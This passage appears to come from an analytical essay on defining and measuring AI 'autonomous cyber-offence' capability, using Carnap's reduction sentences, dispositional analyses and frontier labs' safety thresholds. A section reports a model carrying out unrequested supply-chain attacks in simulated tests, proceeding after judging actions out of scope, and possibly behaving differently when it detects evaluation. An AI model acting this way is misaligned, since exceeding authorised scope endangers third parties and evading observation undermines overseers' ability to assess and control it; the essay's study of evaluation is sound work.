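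It does so, however, only if the tests agree. For any system that takes both, Cap has the same truth value as R₁ and also the same truth value as R₂, so R₁ and R₂ must match:

(T₁(x) and T₂(x)) → (R₁(x) ↔ R₂(x))

The remaining claim, that every system given both tests passes both or fails both, does not contain the word "capable". It is a claim about the world, so no laboratory can make it true by choosing its definitions. Carnap made the same point about electric current. It is a physical fact that a certain movement of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver deposited per minute, and one can state that fact without mentioning current.

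Each additional test classifies more of the undetermined systems, but it also adds claims that pairs of tests agree. With *n* tests, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs have to agree, which is six for Carnap's four methods of measuring current and 45 for a laboratory with ten cyber tests. Bridgman let physicists use one name for two procedures once they had found that the results agreed. For Carnap, using one name already commits the laboratory to that agreement, even for systems that have taken only one of the tests.

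The four systems come out as follows. The first three columns of verdicts use the range alone.

| System | Capable if and only if (attempts → passes) | Capable if and only if (attempts and passes) | One reduction sentence | Two reduction sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passed the range | Capable | Capable | Capable | Capable |
| B: failed the range | Not capable | Not capable | Not capable | Not capable |
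| C: took neither test | Capable | Not capable | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| D: passed the range, failed the exploit test | Capable | Capable | Capable | Contradiction |

### When the tests disagree

D is capable according to the first reduction sentence and not capable according to the second. The laboratory can't just record D as an anomaly and keep using both sentences, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including "C is capable" and "C is not capable".

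According to Carnap, if accepted scientific laws already imply that the two tests will disagree, adopting both sentences makes a language inconsistent from the start. If it is an open question whether the tests agree, the language is consistent, and a contradiction arises only when someone observes a case like D. Evaluators are nearly always in the second situation, and such cases need not be rare. For example, if a laboratory set its pass marks at Claude Opus 4.5's level on AISI's narrow tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5's level on AISI's range, DeepSeek V4-Pro would pass one test and fail the other.

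When an observation conflicts with a scientific system, scientists have to revise something, but logic alone doesn't determine what. In his *Logical Syntax* of 1934, Carnap wrote that they may change a physical law, reject the report of the observation or even change the rules of logic. He held that a test applies to the whole system of hypotheses, not to a single one.

Evaluators are unlikely to change the rules of logic, but they can deal with D in several other ways. They might reject one of the results. If they find that D completed the range only because someone had left an administrator's password in a file, they may decide that this doesn't count as a pass, and D is then classified as not capable. If they find instead that the exploit test ran with too small a token budget, then D never met the second test condition, so the second reduction sentence doesn't apply and D is classified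 as capable.

If both results stand, the laboratory has to change the sentences. It could keep only the half of the second sentence that deals with passes, T₂(x) → (R₂(x) → Cap(x)), so that failing the exploit test no longer counts against a system. D would then be capable, but any system that failed the exploit test and never attempted the range would become undetermined again. The laboratory could also split the term, as Bridgman would have, and say that D has one capability and lacks another. It would then have to decide which of the two its safety framework is about.

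These repairs lead to different verdicts, so a developer that wants to release D has a reason to prefer some of them. A laboratory can reduce this temptation by deciding beforehand which sentence it will revise. For an ability, dropping the half that deals with failures seems the best default, because systems fail for many reasons unrelated to their abilities, but a system is unlikely to complete 32 steps of an attack by accident, provided that someone has checked for shortcuts.

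### The burnt match and the law about its material

Carnap was sure that his match had not been soluble, but the reduction sentence for solubility leaves this undetermined. He therefore added a law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been put in water and did not dissolve, so they are insoluble by the reduction sentence, and the match, which was also wood, was insoluble by the law. Adding the law leaves fewer bodies undetermined, but it doesn't help with a body whose substance nobody has ever put in water.

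On Carnap's account, such a law is partly a discovery and partly a convention. Scientists discover it by testing things, because "soluble" already has a meaning for tested things and two samples of one substance could turn out to differ. They then decide to use the word so that the law also holds for things nobody has tested. No experiment on the burnt match could count against that decision.

A similar law for AI would be that two systems of the same kind are either both capable or both not capable. This looks safe if "the same kind" means identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the same scaffold and the same settings. If C were an exact copy of B on another company's servers, the law would classify C as not capable. A broader definition, such as "built on the same model", would cover many more systems but with less certainty.

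Evaluators can use test results to check whether a kind is too broad. Together with the reduction sentence for the range, the law implies that any two systems of the same kind that attempt the range get the same result. Suppose that A and B are the same model in two different scaffolds. Since A passed and B failed, "built on the same model" is too broad, and the kind must also specify the scaffold. This check works only on systems that evaluators have tested. Applying the law to C, which is untested, is a convention, as it was for the match.

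The philosopher Gustav Bergmann thought that a law like this could rescue the first explicit definition. He proposed to analyse "the match was not soluble" as two statements: that the match was wooden and that no wooden object is soluble. Pap (1978), in *Disposition Concepts and Extensional Logic*, replied that this gives a reason for believing the match insoluble but doesn't explain what "soluble" means, since the word occurs again in the law. The law is also false if "soluble" has the meaning given by the first definition, because that definition counts every piece of wood that has never been in water as soluble.

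### A definition that is never finished

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers found it deeply problematic that Carnap's reduction sentence leaves open whether untested things have the property. In *Dispositions and modals*, Anthony regards an undefined property as a fault, but a smaller one than a property that automatically belongs to every untested thing. Carnap thought scientists could replace a set of reduction sentences with a definition once the set settled every case. That is unlikely to happen with AI systems, since developers keep producing new ones. A company that writes "capable of autonomous cyber-offence" into its safety framework is therefore using a term whose meaning will keep expanding after the framework takes effect. Two people can agree on every test result to date and still disagree about what the term should cover next.

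The Finnish philosopher Eino Kaila and, later, Thomas Storer were among those who kept looking for an explicit definition that used only the material conditional. One approach is to put the law about materials into the definition. A thing is then soluble if and only if it belongs to some kind of which at least one member has been in water, and every member that has been in water dissolved. Wood is not such a kind, but the burnt match can still qualify through another kind, because the definition doesn't restrict what counts as one. For example, a kind could consist of only the match and one particular lump of sugar that dissolved in someone's tea. The sugar is the only member that has been in water, and it dissolved, so the match counts as soluble. The definition works only with a list of the kinds that count, and identifying those kinds is the empirical work that Carnap had left for later.

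In 1945 Kaila suggested instead that if nobody has carried out the test on a thing, the statement that it has the property is neither true nor false. Pap remarks that this fits well with Carnap's reduction sentences, and the two approaches give matching results for systems A, B and C. But Carnap kept the ordinary two truth values, so "C is capable or C is not capable" is true even though neither half follows from the reduction sentence. On Kaila's view neither half has a truth value, so he needs a further rule to determine whether the whole sentence is true.

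They also differ about the match. Nobody will ever put it in water, so on Kaila's proposal "the match was soluble" will never be true or false, and the law about wood cannot change that. Kaila could amend the proposal so that a statement lacks a truth value only when neither a test nor a law settles it, but he would then be using most of Carnap's method. In practice, an evaluator can safely enter "undetermined" in a table as a third value beside "capable" and "not capable", as long as everyone understands that the entry may change even if the system does not.

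### Convention and fact in the same sentences

A more serious objection is that two reduction sentences for one term set how evaluators will use the word "capable" and also imply that the two tests agree. When a case like D turns up, it is hard to tell whether the laboratory has discovered something or merely defined "capable" badly.

Carnap's partial answer was to separate the factual part from the convention. For the two cyber tests, the factual part is the statement that every system given both tests passes both or fails both. The rest can then be a pure convention that if this statement is true, both reduction sentences hold. Carnap later divided whole theories into a factual and a conventional part. Of the four systems, D makes the factual statement false, so the convention no longer implies either reduction sentence. The laboratory therefore also loses its verdicts on A and B, although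 nothing was wrong with the tests of those systems. A laboratory would surely keep those verdicts and repair one of the reduction sentences, but Carnap's division does not show which one to repair.

Carl Hempel went further in 1952. As Lutz reports, he argued that scientists introduce terms such as "mass" together in a theory and then connect the theory to observation, rather than giving each term its meaning separately through chains of reduction sentences. Item response theory treats ability this way, since evaluators can estimate ability and task difficulty together from the same results. D is then no contradiction, because a system of middling ability can be expected to pass an easier test and fail a harder one. But the estimate is a position on a scale, and someone still has to decide where on that scale "capable" begins.

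## Capabilities as dispositions: what a system would do if tested

Many philosophers after Carnap wanted a verdict even on an untested system such as C. During the 1950s they came to accept that no definition built on the material conditional would work, and they turned to a different conditional. They now asked what would happen if C attempted the range, rather than what happens if it does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), philosophers always saw that "soluble" is closely linked to "would dissolve if put into water". They neglected the link for decades, partly because strict empiricists distrusted it and partly because nobody had a good account of what makes a "would" statement true. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave such an account around 1970. Roughly, "if C were to attempt the range, it would pass" is true if C passes in the possible situations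 where it makes the attempt and as little else as possible differs from the actual situation.

A statement about what would happen in a test, unlike a material conditional, isn't automatically true when the test never takes place. Carnap's match was not soluble, because it would not have dissolved if someone had put it in water before he burnt it. A lump of sugar that burnt up before anyone wet it was still soluble, because it would have dissolved. C likewise either has the capability or lacks it, even if nobody ever finds out which. Two evaluators who disagree about C therefore disagree about a fact, whereas under Carnap's scheme they may only be disagreeing about how to extend a word. A test provides evidence about whether C has the capability, but that evidence can mislead.

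Randomness makes it less definite whether a system would pass a test. If a system passes about 83% of the time, neither "it would pass" nor "it would fail" is true. The obvious remedy is to say that it would pass with probability 0.83, as recent work on measuring AI systems does.

### Finks, masks and mimics

A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted what philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis:

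x is disposed to give result R under conditions T if and only if x would give R if it were under T.

Everyday words such as "fragile" don't specify T or R. It's unclear whether a fragile thing has to shatter or only crack, and whether twisting counts as well as striking. Lewis therefore first decides which conditions and result the word refers to, and then analyses the disposition to give that result under those conditions. For "capable of autonomous cyber-offence", an evaluation protocol specifies the conditions and result.

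In 1994, C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and switches the current on. The wire would conduct if touched, so an analysis based on what it would do if tested classifies it as live, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, like a safety cut-out that switches off the current in a live wire at the first touch. Martin called such dispositions "finkish", and a fink is anything that causes a test to change the disposition being tested.

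Elicitation can be a fink, meaning that it can create the capability it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a protocol includes extra training in attack techniques. A system with no skill at exploiting flaws might complete the range at the end because the protocol taught it how. The system would pass if evaluators ran the protocol, even though it lacked the capability beforehand.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A wine glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if someone struck the parcel. A content filter that intercepts a language model's harmful output is a mask in the same sense. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a polystyrene dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates polystyrene hears it and comes to tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it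 isn't fragile. A more familiar case is a small child who can't read but appears to, because she recites a bedtime book from memory.

Some philosophers reply that these cases leave the simple analysis intact. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not when struck. These are different dispositions, and the simple analysis gives the right answer for both. A drawback of this view is that two glasses with exactly the same structure have different dispositions if only one is in a box. Similarly, a model behind a filter would lack a capability that an identical unfiltered model has. This describes the filtered product reasonably well, but it describes the model badly if someone might steal it.

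### Lewis's repair

In 1997 Lewis proposed a more careful analysis. In a slightly simplified version, x is disposed to give R under T if and only if x has some intrinsic property B (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) such that, if x were under T and kept B for long enough, T and B would together cause x to give R.

This deals with finks. The live wire with the safety cut-out has free electrons, and it would conduct if it kept whatever makes it live while someone touched it. The system that learns to attack during its own test is also classified correctly. It would have failed if it had kept its original weights throughout, so it did not have the capability beforehand.

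Masks and mimics are still counterexamples after the repair. The wrapped glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. The dish keeps the structure that makes its distinctive sound, and that structure helps cause its destruction. Lewis responded by describing T and R more precisely, so that the glass has to be struck without packing and the dish has to break by a direct and standard process, without an angry bystander. But this fits badly with his own view that dispositions are intrinsic, because he can now say that the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, whereas an identical unwrapped glass is.

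Many philosophers add instead that the test must take place under standard conditions. Critics object that the claim can exclude every kind of interference only by becoming empty, as in "the glass would break if struck, unless something stopped it from breaking". Phrases such as "with adequate elicitation" in safety frameworks can be empty in the same way. If evaluators count elicitation as adequate only when the system succeeds, every system has every capability that some amount of elicitation would produce. The phrase is meaningful only if evaluators can define adequate elicitation without looking at the result.

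David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which something strikes it. Packing affects only a few of these situations, so a wrapped glass is still fragile. The account also allows one glass to be more fragile than another. However, there are infinitely many such situations, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. Proportions may also be the wrong thing to count for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random and needs only one that works, however many others fail.

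### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of model abilities

Since G. E. Moore in the early 20th century, philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way, holding that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this analysis to language models. They take no position on whether a model is an agent, and they define "try" in a minimal sense that they think evaluators can test for.

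Their account starts with an operationalisation construct, a way of turning a task into test items with a rule for success on each. For adding two-digit numbers, an item is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success means giving their sum. The background conditions are all the other circumstances of the test, such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and any tools or filters. In protocol terms, the items and background conditions together make up T, and the success rule fixes R.

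They think most people in machine learning work with a definition like this, which they call orthodox:

A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the test items.

This definition has two advantages. The word "reliably" excludes an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks every word fragment at random, whatever the question, and so could produce any answer by luck. The phrase "there is some set" means that a model can have an ability even if it fails to show it under a poor prompt. Success in one setting therefore establishes the ability, but failure in one setting establishes very little. AISI similarly described the results on its hardest cyber range as showing a model's minimum capabilities, not its upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five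 hours*.

The orthodox definition is flawed because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he sorts them by whether they are battered and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Their real example is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found in 2019 that three crude rules largely explained its scores. One rule was to answer yes whenever the sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer.

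The same thing can happen with the background conditions. If a prompting strategy computed each sum and then gave the model the number to output, almost any chat model would count as able to add under the orthodox definition. By the same reasoning, a model would count as capable of exploitation if its scaffold already contained a finished exploit and the model only had to write "go".

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

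A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test items when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

They count an output as trying if it meets the "directed at" condition. To test for this, an evaluator changes the input and checks whether the output changes when the difference matters to the task and stays the same when it doesn't.

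### The test on a sum and on an attack

Harding and Sharadin compare three prompts that can all produce the answer 57. In the first, the user asks for 23 + 34. In the second, the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and in the third, to output a random number between 50 and 60.

| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Is the output directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
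| Plain question | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57" | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | No |
| "Output a random number" | Probably changes | Probably changes | No |

An evaluator should try several rewordings, because a model that chooses at random among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 will repeat 57 about one time in eleven. A model can also pass this test and get the sum wrong. If it answers 56 however the question is worded, and 57 when 23 becomes 24, it is adding incorrectly.

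The evaluation protocol follows from the definition. Evaluators generate many test items and give them to the model under several sets of background conditions. They discard every output in which the model was not trying to do the task, as judged by a test they fixed in advance. The model has the ability if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining items under at least one set of conditions.

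A hypothetical cyber test uses 50 simulated machines, each with one flaw that the system must exploit to retrieve a hidden string. To check whether the system is trying, the evaluators change each machine's flaw and string, which should change what the system does, and separately rename the machine, which should not. Suppose the system refuses on 20 machines. On another five, it submits the right string without examining the machine and keeps submitting that string after the evaluators replace it, so it had evidently seen those exercises before. On the remaining 25, it targets whichever flaw is present and succeeds 20 times. Its raw score is 25 out of 50, or 50%. Excluding the refusals and those five exercises, its score is 20 out of 25, or 80%.

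This test is somewhat harder to apply to attacks than to sums. Two runs of an attack never match word for word, so evaluators have to compare something coarser than the exact output, such as which flaw the system pursued, and someone has to judge that. Harding and Sharadin leave open which test is right for systems that have a language model as one component. In a long attack, a system may also try for 12 steps and then drift off task or give up, so evaluators would need to check at each stage whether it is still trying.

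Separating attempts from successes clarifies what different kinds of elicitation do. If a system can succeed only when it tries, then:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries)

According to Harding and Sharadin, showing a model a few worked examples mostly raises the first factor, because the examples make clear which task it should do. Prompting it to reason step by step raises the second. Training on people's preferences between answers, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. Their evidence is that such training changes a model relatively little, clever prompts get around it, and a small amount of further training undoes it.

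### A model that never tries

Suppose the system refuses on all 50 machines, whatever the prompt. The evaluators discard all 50 outputs, leaving nothing to score. Read strictly, the definition is then satisfied, because there is no item on which the system tried and failed. A pocket calculator would satisfy it for the same reason, which is the problem Carnap had with his match. If the evaluators require at least a few attempts, the last step of the protocol leads them to conclude that the system lacks the ability. Neither verdict is based on evidence about whether the system can attack a machine.

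Harding and Sharadin give a partial answer. They rightly warn against relying on results from a few attempts, since a system with a true success rate of 37% will succeed on three attempts out of three about 5% of the time. They suggest that in such cases evaluators look at the model's internal states instead of its behaviour. When the system makes no attempts, the best entry for the protocol is probably Carnap's "undetermined", because trying has in effect become part of the test condition and the system never met it.

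They discuss the underlying puzzle using an imaginary model trained so perfectly against hate speech that no prompt could ever make it try to produce any. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it still has the ability. They admit they are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "try".

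Theories of human ability have long faced this problem. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but can't bring himself to choose to. To handle such cases, Harding and Sharadin could borrow an amendment from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success at the task if it tried that action. They measure availability by how probable the model's outputs make the action. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability, because nothing it is at all likely to do leads to hate speech.

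The amendment helps with the imaginary case, but real models are harder to classify. A model that samples from its full range of outputs gives every string some probability, however small, so availability is a matter of degree. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and the right one depends on who might use the system. A probability of one in a trillion is effectively zero for a customer who can only type prompts, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until the probability is high. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained system as a new model, but they add that if very little computation is needed to elicit an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original had it. They suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the ability is to elicit. For safety purposes, that measure would be more useful than a yes-or-no judgment about whether the model has the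 ability.

Choi imagines an object with the structure of a fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy that structure the moment anything struck it. He says the object isn't fragile, but several philosophers disagree. A model whose own weights make it refuse raises the same unsettled question about whether it has the capability.

### A capability as a curve

Both the simple analysis and Harding and Sharadin's give a yes or no, although dispositions come in degrees. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose to measure a disposition by how the probability of a behaviour changes with the situation:

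p(*v* | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour, such as completing an attack. The symbol π stands for the features of the situation that affect whether the behaviour happens, and θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with those features. For a wine glass, π is mainly the force of the impact, and one measures fragility by finding the force that breaks the glass. Evaluators should hold the system fixed, vary π and record how often *v* occurs.

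They divide the features in π into two groups. Features in the first group make the task harder, and a capability is a disposition whose probability varies with these demands. For cyber-attacks, the demands they suggest are the complexity of the exploit chain, the novelty of the vulnerability and the amount of specialist knowledge required. Features in the second group make the behaviour more or less attractive to the system, for example whether the user gives a moral justification or whether anyone seems to be watching. A propensity varies with these incentives and has the same formula as a capability.

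A benchmark average loses this information. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight respond, the tea's temperature reading is 62.5%. This number tends to be higher for hotter tea, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available and can't be extended to anything hotter than they can register.

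Two imaginary systems, tested on equal numbers of tasks with one to four steps, show what this means for a release decision.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 62.5% |
| F | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |

The averages are identical, but F would lead by 60% to 50% without the one-step tasks, and E would lead by 100% to 67.5% with only the one-step and two-step tasks. F is the greater concern for anyone worried about five-step attacks, which only the separate columns show.

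Voudouris and colleagues also criticise item response theory because it infers a task's difficulty from the test results. A high difficulty then means only that many systems failed the task. It doesn't explain why they failed, and it can't be used to predict the difficulty of a new task. They want researchers to determine a task's demands before testing any system, for instance by counting steps. They also object that a system's estimated ability changes when other systems join the comparison. That seems overstated, because if the model fits the data, adding systems should change only the zero point and unit of the scale, apart from sampling error. But their main criticism holds, because an evaluator can use the theory to predict results only on tasks whose difficulty somebody has already estimated, and a release decision usually concerns tasks that nobody has run.

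For tasks too dangerous to run at all, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the demands of harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating from the results. An evaluator might measure how the success rate falls as ordinary software repairs require more steps, then use that trend to estimate the success rate for an attack of a given length. This would also help in evaluating a system that willingly repairs software but refuses to carry out attacks.

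A rough calculation shows how much the predicted success rate depends on the difficulty of each step. Suppose a system completes 80% of ten-step repairs, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. It then fails about 2.2% of steps. If the steps of an attack are equally hard, it should complete a 32-step attack 49% of the time (0.8^3.2). If they are twice as likely to fail, the figure falls to 24%. Testing repairs alone cannot show whether attack steps are harder, or by how much. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this when they say the main scientific challenge is to find demands that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

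They compare the method to the way engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Engineers can infer the strength of a piece of steel from its hardness, but only because other people have broken many samples and recorded how hardness relates to strength. AI evaluators would need similar records from systems tested on both the harmless and the dangerous tasks. A simulated network makes this possible for cyber-offence. In biology, a realistic test might mean making a pathogen, so evaluators most need to extrapolate there but have the least evidence for checking whether the extrapolation is right.

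### Astra's unrequested attacks

A finding from September 2026 tests the division between capability and propensity. AISI reported that in simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra ran without the classifiers that normally block such activity.

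Some of the evidence supports reading these figures as propensities. The models chose to attack without a request, and when AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, Astra often did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

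But AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on capability as well as inclination. Astra is also the more capable model. On Zero Energy, the hardened range that AISI reported on in December, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% could therefore come from how often each model starts an attack or how often it finishes one. Suppose Astra started an attack in 40% of runs and finished 73% of those, which gives 29.2%. Sol's 6.3% would follow if it were equally inclined to attack, also starting in 40% of runs, but finished only 16% of its attacks. It would also follow if Sol finished 73% of its attacks but started them in fewer than 9% of runs, which would make Astra more than four times as inclined to attack.

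To find out which is closer to the truth, evaluators could count the runs in which each model began an unsanctioned attack, whether or not it finished. They could also ask each model to carry out the same attack with permission, which would estimate how often it succeeds when it tries. They would also need more runs to check the zero for GPT-5.5, because AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model. If AISI had done 50 runs, for example, a true rate of nearly 6% would still produce no attacks about one time in twenty.

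Demands and incentives may also be harder to separate than Voudouris and colleagues suggest. If a system attacks outside targets because it can't finish its assigned work inside the permitted ones, making that work harder increases both the demands of doing it within the rules and the incentive to break them.

OpenAI found the opposite order in its own tests, with Astra less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes a larger gap from the launch announcement, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. These results are compatible with AISI's. If a propensity is a curve, two models' curves can cross, and each organisation may have tested on a different side of the crossing. Together, the two organisations'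 results rule out a single ranking of the models by how well they keep to their limits. In a later update to Astra's safety report, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

How much the distinction between capability and propensity matters depends on the risk. OpenAI treats misuse of Astra by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm. The risk of misuse depends on capability, because a malicious user supplies the request and will look for whatever wording makes the model comply. The risk of unauthorised action depends on both capability and propensity, so a highly capable model with a low propensity to act without authorisation could be safer than a weaker one with a high propensity. Each attack that Sol or Astra completed in AISI's simulations is evidence of that model's capability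 under those conditions. GPT-5.5 did not attack when nobody had asked it to, but this does not show whether it could have.

AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that a model may behave differently once it detects signs of a simulation. The test could suggest a propensity the model doesn't have, if it attacks more freely than it would on the open internet because it treats its targets as unreal, or hide one it does have, if it holds back because it detects that it may be watched. The problem may be growing, since the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising evaluations. Evaluators can vary how realistic a simulation looks, but they can't responsibly run the test on the real internet. AISI instead relied on its reading of the transcripts and on earlier incidents,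 and concluded that it is "possible" the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

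## How autonomous cyber-offence is defined by test conditions and results

Developers describe dangerous cyber capability in words, so evaluators have to choose which test conditions and results represent it. Some describe something the system does, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Others describe what people could do with the system's help, or how much damage might follow. Evaluators can observe a break-in during a test, but not expected damage.

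### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, equipped with tools and without human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ...". A zero-day exploit is attack code for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish.

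Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) defines Amazon's threshold as the point at which a non-expert could use a model to find and attack valuable weaknesses that they could not have found and attacked with public tools and research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research but, as of its April 2026 revision, none specific to cyber-offence.

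| Threshold | Act | Target | Human involvement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Reasonably hardened targets, or flaws that matter in practice | Little, since the model automates the work | Listed separately |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits, or devising and executing new attack strategies | Many hardened real-world critical systems, or hardened targets | None, or only a broad goal | Listed separately |
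| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helping with high-impact attacks | Not specified | Not specified | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Amazon, critical threshold | Enabling someone to find and exploit flaws | High-value vulnerabilities | A non-expert uses the model | Not specified |

OpenAI lists the harms it fears beside each threshold, but an evaluator doesn't have to forecast them to decide whether a model has crossed it. For High, OpenAI worries that automation will multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. For Critical, it worries about catastrophic attacks on military or industrial systems, or on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It calls harm severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

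Google puts the harm inside the threshold, so an evaluator does have to forecast it. A simple way to write the additional expected harm per year is:

N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀

N is the number of attempted attacks, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage from a success. The subscript 1 stands for a world in which attackers have the model, and 0 for a world without generative AI, which is Google's baseline. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, each success costs $500 million, and attackers make 100 attempts with or without it. The additional expected harm is $1 billion, or $10 billion if they make 1,000 attempts. Cyber tests provide evidence mainly about p₁, so evaluators who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the model has reached the level.

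The baseline also means that a model can reach Google's level even if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google connects this threshold to tests by setting an "alert threshold" slightly below it. Google can use test results, expert opinion or other information to decide whether a model has reached the alert threshold, and if it has, Google analyses the model more closely. If that analysis finds that the model is still far from the higher threshold and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold. This makes sense if the old one was too easy to reach, but the same score could then trigger an analysis for one model and not for the next.

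### Changes of wording in 2026

Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have redefined its cyber levels in the first nine months of 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April, and the only cyber change it lists is a stricter recommendation for protecting model weights from theft.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in, but the paper contained no new threshold. Two weeks later, the company placed Astra at Critical using essentially the old conditions.

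OpenAI has also paraphrased its levels in ways that would change which tests are relevant. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework's definition of High doesn't mention zero-days, so a model that automates attacks through known but unpatched flaws could meet that definition without meeting the paraphrase's zero-day criterion. A model that helps a skilled intruder stay hidden but can't complete an operation by itself meets the paraphrase's assistance criterion and might not meet the framework's definition. Evaluators can test for automation by running the model alone, but to test for that kind of assistance they would have to compare people working with and without the model.

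The framework and OpenAI's summary differ in a similar way at the Critical level. When OpenAI announced its decision on Astra, it summarised the level as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given "the right tools and access". The framework's phrase "without human intervention" excludes any help during the attempt. The summary excludes only step-by-step guidance, so a session in which an expert redirects the model twice would satisfy it. The summary also doesn't specify what access is "right", which affects the difficulty of the task because a model that starts with an employee's account has an easier task than one that starts outside the network.

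OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to Google's approach. It describes cyber-offence as a risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. This defines cyber-offence by its possible effects on the world, whereas another OpenAI document defines it by what a model does.

### The Last Ones as a test of whole operations

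A laboratory could test whether a model can automate a whole cyber operation with The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. The range has no active defenders and allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later saved version of the model did so in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

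None of these numbers is a verdict until someone chooses the result that counts as showing the capability. One possible reduction sentence is:
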